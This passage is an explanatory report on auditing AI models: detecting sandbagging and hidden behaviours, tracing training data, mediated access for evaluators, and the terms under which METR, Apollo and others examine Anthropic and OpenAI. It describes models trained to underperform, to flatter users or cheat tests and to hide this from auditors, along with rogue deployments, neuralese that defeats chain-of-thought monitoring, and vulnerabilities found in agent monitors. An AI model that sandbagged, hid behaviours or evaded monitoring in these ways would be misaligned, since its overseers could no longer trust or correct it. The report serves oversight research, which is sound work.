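| 1 | Read test transcripts, question the models and examine their activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Also train the models further | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Activation-based methods correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model but also raised false alarms. More access helped in the second phase, though the team still did worse than chance. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer consistently brought out its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Only one team was tested, and other auditors might do better or worse.

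The team had no information about how the models had acquired their behaviour. Accurate training records would probably have settled the matter, because the researchers had deliberately trained two of the models to underperform. Records would help less with a model that had accidentally learned to sandbag.

### Do auditors need the weights?

AuditBench used an AI agent instead of human teams, which made many more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

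The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the weights. This tool used a second AI model to write many different passages of text for the model under investigation to continue.

White-box tools did less well. On the versions where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the versions trained most strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them. The agent did not always reach the right answer even when the tools gave it useful evidence. In one case, sparse autoencoders picked out concepts related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

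This somewhat weakens the claim that auditors need white-box access. The experiment measured how well one AI agent could use the tools, and a human expert might have understood the clue about programming contests. The best black-box tools also needed more than a chat window, because they controlled the exact text the model received, including the parts that mark who is speaking. A developer could give auditors this control without giving them access to the weights.

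Other experiments suggest that white-box access matters most when a model's own account is missing or false. In *Pando* (2026), black-box questioning did at least as well as every white-box method when models explained their decisions faithfully, but some white-box methods had an advantage when the models did not do so. One of the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) refused to say whether it knew the user's gender, while its activations clearly indicated that it took the user to be female. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a white-box tool that matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tests of this kind. In AuditBench, the same type of tool was among the better white-box tools, but the best black-box tools did better.

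These results may not apply to problems that arise without anyone intending them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers implanted a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find natural ones.

Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging game gave auditors the training data. In small tests by Lamerton and Roger, questioning models mostly failed to reveal a hidden bias, while an AI monitor that read samples of the training data flagged some of the examples that had caused it. The data was more useful than black-box access in this case, though they accept that a more sophisticated attacker might be able to disguise the examples. An auditor would also need data from the training stage where the tampering happened, and developers rarely publish that.

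### Tracing an answer to its training data

A user who wonders where a model picked up a claim can sometimes look it up, if the training data is open. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for Ai2's models. For the largest version of OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
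2. It keeps the passages that are longest and use the least common words. A typical answer of 458 tokens yields about 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It combines overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation.

To make this fast, Ai2 sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A search can then rule out half of the remaining positions at each step, so in principle about 42 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

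For example, OLMo's response to a user included the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and showed the documents, some with a link to the original web page. The user could then judge whether the source was reliable.

OLMoTrace shows that a passage is in the data but not that it caused the answer. The model might have learned the same fact from many other pages that worded it differently. The tool also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found it ineffective on snippets longer than about 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

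OLMoTrace needs only a model's answer and its training data, so open weights don't help a user trace an answer if the training data is secret. DeepSeek could offer the same service for R1, and Anthropic could offer it for Claude without releasing any weights. But the tool shows users parts of the training data, which developers have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep private.

### What do weights reveal about training data?

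Sometimes a model has memorised a text well enough to recite it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%.

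The 0.1% threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. Even at 90% per token, it would reproduce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A model can hardly predict a novel that well unless it has memorised the text.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by prompting the model with a few words from the first chapter. This is strong evidence that the book was in the training data, but it does not show where the developer got its copy or whether the developer had a licence. A failed test does not show that a book was absent, because models do not memorise most of their training data.

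For texts that a model has not memorised, researchers use membership inference, which tests whether the model predicts a document slightly better than it would have if the developer had left it out of the training data. This is difficult because normally nobody has a version of the model trained without that document to compare it with.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and replaced some of the original data with the chosen documents. Ai2's official model had seen the same data in the same order, apart from these substitutions.

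Even with this ideal comparison, Banaei and colleagues could rarely tell whether the model had seen a particular document once. When they allowed the test to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, it caught only 3.8% of the used ones. Their later refinements raised this to 31.4%. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance.

If an auditor ran the unrefined test on 1,000 documents, 100 of which the developer had used, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine, so most of the flags would be wrong.

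The test works better on larger collections. With 13 pairs of documents, it had an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used one document from each pair. It also works better on documents repeated in the training data, and it detected most of the scientific papers that appeared there between four and eight times. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than the author of one essay, as long as the newspaper also has similar articles that it knows the developer did not use.

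Banaei and colleagues could do all this only because OLMo 2 is fully open. They needed the data to confirm which documents the model had not already been trained on, and the recipe to repeat the training. In practice, an auditor would not have an identical comparison model, but could follow the recipe to train a similar one and would then need 14 pairs instead of 13. An auditor who had only an earlier snapshot of the model would need 87 pairs. The test works least well for models like R1, where outsiders need it most, because they have neither the data nor the full recipe.

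The results are from one small model and could differ for larger ones. However, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), which trained thousands of models for comparison, also found that such tests had limited success under practical conditions. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) reports a method that trains the model further to see what it can reconstruct, and it consistently did better than earlier methods. Weights may therefore contain more information about training data than researchers can yet extract.

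These error rates matter in a legal dispute. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes that a developer did not use an essay, the essay's author has to prove otherwise with a test that misses most cases. If the law presumed that the developer did use it, the developer would have to produce its records, which are much better evidence.

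### Estimating the mixture

Outsiders can estimate the general make-up of a dataset more easily than they can identify its contents. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) had models write 5,000 to 10,000 passages each without a prompt, then sorted the passages by type. The proportion of web text in the output correlated with its proportion in the training data at 0.92. Estimates of stylistic details were less reliable.

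Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used the weights instead. Their method needs a model from before and after fine-tuning, and fills in the path between them by mixing the two sets of weights:

*θ*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*θ*(before) + *α θ*(after)

Raising *α* from 0 to 1 gives a series of imitation snapshots. At each one, the researchers take sample texts from every category and calculate how training on them would change the weights. If a category's texts would move the weights in the direction they actually moved, the developer probably used a lot of text from that category.

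In the best tests, the estimated share of each category was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two small, old models. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points, so the improvement for GPT-2 was modest. The categories were also simple ones, such as news topics and review ratings. The method needs samples from the source of the training data, and an outsider studying R1 would first have to guess that source. The method is therefore not yet much of a threat to a developer that wants to keep its data mixture secret.

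Morris and colleagues used a similar comparison to find substitutes for a model's fine-tuning data. They searched public web pages for texts that would push the original model towards the fine-tuned one. In a test, a model trained on these substitutes sorted 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 88% for one trained on the real data and 65% for one trained on random pages. The substitutes could be valuable to a rival that wants a similar model, but they are much less useful to a copyright owner, who needs to know what data the developer used.

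### Rebuilding a model from its documentation

Complete documentation could in principle make up for missing weights, because someone with the data, code and settings could retrain the model. The retrained model would not have to be an exact copy to be useful. In Banaei and colleagues' test, a model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well for comparison as the official model.

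But rebuilding a model takes far more information than a system card or a data summary provides, and larger models cost more to rebuild. A university can repeat part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, but only another large developer could afford to do the same for a frontier model. Publishing everything needed to rebuild a frontier model would therefore help competitors more than it would help most researchers, who could learn more at lower cost from controlled access to the original.

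### Which gaps can outsiders fill?

| What is missing | What outsiders have | Can they work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Weights | Yes, from the file itself |
| Training compute | Weights | Only if they also know the amount of training data |
| Broad types of training data | Weights | Roughly |
| Whether the developer used a particular document | Weights | Rarely, unless the model memorised it or saw it several times |
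| Where the data came from, and under what licence | Weights | No |
| Experiments that failed, and the reasons for decisions | Weights | No |
| How the model behaves | Documentation | Partly, if the developer tested for the behaviour and reported it honestly |
| Why the model behaves that way | Documentation | No, except where the developer deliberately trained the behaviour and says so |

Weights are most useful for recovering facts about the model itself, such as the parameter count that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, and least useful for recovering facts about what the developer did. No analysis of a model can recover a licensing contract, because text has the same effect on the weights whether or not the developer paid for it.

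Documentation has a different weakness, because readers have to trust it. Access to the weights can sometimes expose a false statement. If a developer says it removed a novel from its training data and the model can recite the whole book, the statement is almost certainly wrong. But the statement may be false even if the model cannot recite the book, and only the developer's records could show whether it is.

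## Can outsiders examine secret material without making it public?

A developer can show its records to an auditor without publishing them, and it can let a researcher experiment on a model without handing over the weights. These are forms of mediated access, in which approved outsiders examine secret material under conditions meant to keep it from the public and from rivals. The procedure for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a simple example, because the company shows its method to an authority that decides how much the applicant may see. Several other means could work for AI models:

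| Means | What the outsider sees | What the owner still risks | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled research interface | The results of experiments on the model, but not its weights | Enough results could reveal part of the weights | Findings that other approved researchers could check |
| Secure room | Documents, code or data on the owner's premises | Visitors remember what they read | The visitors' conclusions, after any redactions |
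| Clean team | The secrets of one company or of several rivals | A member may later work for a competitor | A summary with the secrets left out |
| Confidential computing | An agreed output, such as a test score | Flaws in the hardware or software | The score, and proof of which program produced it |
| Court protective order | Whatever is relevant to the lawsuit | A leak, or a judge's decision to unseal the material | Usually nothing, unless the material reaches open court |

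### Controlled research interfaces

A researcher can use a controlled interface to send an experiment to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and return the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service led by Northeastern University, works this way for open-weight models too large for most universities' computers. A developer could run a similar service for a closed model.

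The developer has to be careful about what the interface returns. In the equation for a model's last layer, *z* = *Wh*, a customer sees at most some of the scores, *z*. A researcher who saw both the scores and the hidden numbers, *h*, could work out the whole table of weights, *W*, with simple algebra. This would take as many suitably varied inputs as the model has hidden numbers. In the toy model, which has a width of 2, inputs A and B are enough. The hidden numbers for A are (1, 0), so its scores are the first column of *W*, and the scores for B are the second. For a model with a width of 4,096, the researcher would need only 4,096 inputs.

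One solution is to run researchers' experiments on the developer's computers and give the researchers only the results they need. For example, a researcher could test whether a model has worked out its user's politics by training a classifier to guess them from the model's activations. The researcher needs only the percentage of correct guesses, so the developer doesn't have to release the activations. The developer can also limit the number of experiments and keep a record of them. However, the record shows the developer what the researcher is looking for, and the interface may not allow unusual experiments.

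### Secure rooms and clean teams

An interface is less useful for documents and code, which an outsider usually has to read. The owner can keep them in its own building and control who comes in and what visitors take away.

From 2010, the telecoms company Huawei let staff with security clearance examine its source code at a centre it paid for in Banbury, England. A board led by Britain's cybersecurity agency published annual reports on the work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. The public therefore learned of the problems without seeing any code. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An AI evaluator has the same problem if a developer might submit a different version of its model from the one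 it deploys.

Lack of time can constrain outside investigators as much as secrecy. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often have too little time, as well as limited access and information.

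Clean teams come from company mergers. Two rivals planning to merge may need to compare their prices and costs, but competition law restricts what they can tell each other before the deal closes. So they give the figures to a clean team of outside consultants or separated staff, who report only combined results to the managers.

AI evaluators who work with several developers are in a similar position, and developers worry that they could take secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports two measures under discussion. One would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This is a normal precaution for a clean team, but it would be a burden in a field with few experts. The other would have the laboratory's employees watch the evaluators at work. That could do more damage, because the laboratory's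 staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer in front of a colleague.

Attackers can also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

### Secret models and secret tests

Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer could train its model on test questions it knew in advance. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous to publish. Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that neither the developer nor the evaluator should learn the other's secrets.

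Confidential computing is one way to let outsiders test a secret model without making it public. A special processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and both sides agree in advance on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. The processor also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. The program can include a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that the evaluator can later check whether a model on sale is the one it tested.

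MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind wrote that in another evaluation, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies. As a simpler precaution, MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve sets of questions for its AILuminate benchmark so it can replace the ones in use.

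The protection is not perfect. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from such processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the evaluator's questions are at greater risk if the developer keeps it, and the model's weights are at greater risk if the evaluator keeps it.

Confidential computing is also better suited to tests than to investigations, because the two sides have to agree in advance on what will be released. An investigator who gets a strange result will want to look at material the agreement doesn't cover.

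### Training data in the OpenAI copyright suits

A court can compel a company to show its secrets to an opponent in a lawsuit. The judge issues a protective order, which specifies who may see the material and forbids them to use it outside the case. Anyone who breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court.

Several groups of authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their books without permission. In September 2024, one group agreed with OpenAI on how its lawyers and experts would inspect the training data:

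- OpenAI would provide the data on a secured computer, without an internet connection, at its San Francisco office.
- Visitors would have to show identification, sign a log and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room.
- They could type notes on another computer and take the notes away under supervision, but could not copy any of the data.

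Inspectors who work on the owner's equipment depend on the owner to keep their work safe. The New York Times and the Daily News, which are also suing OpenAI, searched its data on two virtual machines it had set up for them. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on this when, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results saved on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, and the publishers said they had to redo much of the work as a result. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had asked for.

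An inspector with access to the training data can search it for a particular article, whereas tests on a model's weights usually cannot detect a document that appeared only once in that data. Such a search is possible only if the developer has kept the data. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it used to train GPT-3.

The public learned about the deletion only because the papers were no longer secret. A ruling can also make facts public. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote in a case against Anthropic that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. If the parties settle before a ruling, such facts may never become public.

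A protective order works well for the question in the lawsuit, because the people searching the data want to find something and the company cannot easily refuse them. It is of little use for other questions. For example, an expert who found instructions for making a nerve agent while searching the data for novels generally could not tell a safety researcher about them.

### What the European Commission can demand

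Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model without a lawsuit. The Office can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

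Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is probably broad enough to cover weights and activations, although the article does not name them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine the model. Its request for access must explain the purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

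The developer therefore cannot choose its examiner or end the examination when it goes badly. The public may still hear little about it, because the Act's confidentiality rules apply and Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings.

European rules are much vaguer about evaluators invited by developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They acknowledge a conflict, since fuller disclosure helps an evaluator but may expose a developer's design choices.

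### METR's Frontier Risk Report

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 92, so evaluators of American models have to negotiate access. METR did this with several rival companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do and how each company used and monitored them.

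METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report using the non-public information that the companies had approved for disclosure. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but did not think they could have made one that was hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. This arrangement gave METR more independence than in its earlier work, but METR accepted three important limits.

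Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. A fifth company could have joined and then withdrawn because it disliked its private report, so the four companies in the published report are not necessarily typical of those that might take part in such an exercise.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying where.

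Finally, METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It was reluctant to dispute redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but readers cannot tell whether METR would have included the same claims about a company whose cooperation it did not need.

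METR disclosed all this itself and said that future assessments should have clearer standards. With stricter terms, fewer than four companies might have taken part. The option to leave silently makes it less risky for a company to try an unfamiliar process, although this argument will be weaker once the process is familiar.

### The evaluators' conditions

The summer's hacking incidents increased the pressure on developers to give outsiders access. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and other evaluators, who would benefit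 from better terms, also signed.

The signatories set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should control what they write. They should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
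- Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding should be secure if they do.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff. Companies could withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

They accepted that companies need some redactions. A company could remove material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but would have limited time to do so.

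The conditions would rule out a silent exit, since an evaluator could disclose the terms of its access, but they would not settle the hardest disputes. When METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted passages that were both commercially sensitive and important to METR's conclusions. A company could make the same redactions under these conditions, and the signatories did not say who should decide whether its interest was "critical".

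### Who controls publication?

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in some of its talks.

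Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

Reuters also saw a contract, of a type already in use, that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies usually ask the firms they work with to accept such terms. Although the clause does not mention conclusions, an evaluator may be unable to support one without the confidential evidence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation but does not say how it should work.

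### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
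|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | Nobody named |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may receive more access and freedom to publish afterwards. These initial limits are reasonable for a new partner, as long as they are temporary. An evaluator that stayed under them would need the company's permission to publish criticism of it.

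Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Reuters reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. An earlier version of the story, carried by CNA, instead listed "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic could redact. METR can take details into account if it sees them before Anthropic redacts them, and can say whether they affect the conclusions, but if it never sees the architecture, it may not know what it has missed.

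Architecture is commercially valuable, but it can also affect safety. A design that let the model do more of its reasoning in its activations, which researchers call "neuralese", would make monitoring the chain of thought less useful. An evaluator could notice some of the effects in the model's behaviour, but could assess the risk more easily if it knew how the model was built. Architecture matters even more to a researcher studying the activations, because it shows where in the network they come from.

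Since Anthropic announced that METR's embedded staff could publish without a veto, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. METR describes both as external reviews and does not attribute them to the embedded team. Anthropic could still have vetoed the October review, which came out five days after the announcement.

Earlier visits give a better idea of what an embedded team can find. In March, a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. An outsider reading a safety report would be unlikely to discover such faults, especially if the company did not know about them.

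### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them believe their contact with outside evaluators was at least part of the reason OpenAI gave. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an article from NPR, gives both sides. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR and gave him no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that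 "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and said she had been given access for her work and could not get it removed.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

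The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the researchers disclosed, and it might have to reveal confidential information to do so. Either way, the dispute could affect evaluators, because employees who do not know what counts as leaking have a good reason to tell them less. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

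### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for success, and is expected to test the company's monitoring.
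- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors may receive material that OpenAI has never published, including source code, training data and snapshots of models during training. However, their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The most detailed terms are Apollo's, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

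| | The Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior employees who do similar work | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without the architecture | Selected models, data and records, for four months |
| Staff | Private conversations with relevant people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to |
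| Redactions | Only to protect critical interests, within a time limit | Narrow categories, which METR can question in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. One argument for this rule is that employees make mistakes. Anthropic once gave METR an incorrect answer about its training and corrected it only after METR asked for details. But if an employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had not worked for a month, Apollo might have to tell OpenAI something that would help identify the employee in order to get confirmation.

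OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

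Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but argues that the terms do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers also criticised the terms. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

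### Can the public rely on the results?

Companies choose their own evaluators, so they can avoid the most critical ones. But a company needs to know that the people it lets in are competent and will keep its secrets, and a respected evaluator has its own reputation to protect. It is also harder to find four lenient evaluators than one. Some evaluators are still too close to the companies they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Forum's signatories would not want an evaluator to have other significant business with the company it assesses.

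Evaluators also depend on companies to invite them back, even when donors fund their work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but no donor can give it access to Claude. Companies face some pressure too, because people would notice if one expelled an evaluator it had publicly announced. This protects METR's team at Anthropic better than it protected the participants' critics in the May report, when a company could leave without announcing it.

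A public authority can seek access to secret material without the company's invitation. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. If the case proceeds, the state will be able to ask the court for OpenAI's records, probably under a protective order. But a lawsuit normally begins after something has gone wrong, while an embedded evaluator might be able to prevent the problem.

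The public still has to trust evaluators whose evidence it cannot see. In one review of an Anthropic report, METR relied on unpublished evidence and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Using several evaluators helps if they see different evidence. If two evaluators work independently and each has a 70% chance of finding a serious fault, there is only a 9% chance that both will miss it. But if the company gives them the same incomplete records, they may both miss it for the same reason. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed on its contractors' platforms, the logging was off as well, so adding more evaluators to read the logs would not have revealed the failure.

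Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison suggests that outsiders can work among a company's secrets for years without ruining its business. It is less reassuring about independence, because a bank cannot choose its inspectors or set the terms of their access. Bank inspectors' reports are normally confidential, which people accept partly because the regulator can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its concerns, so redactions weaken its only power.
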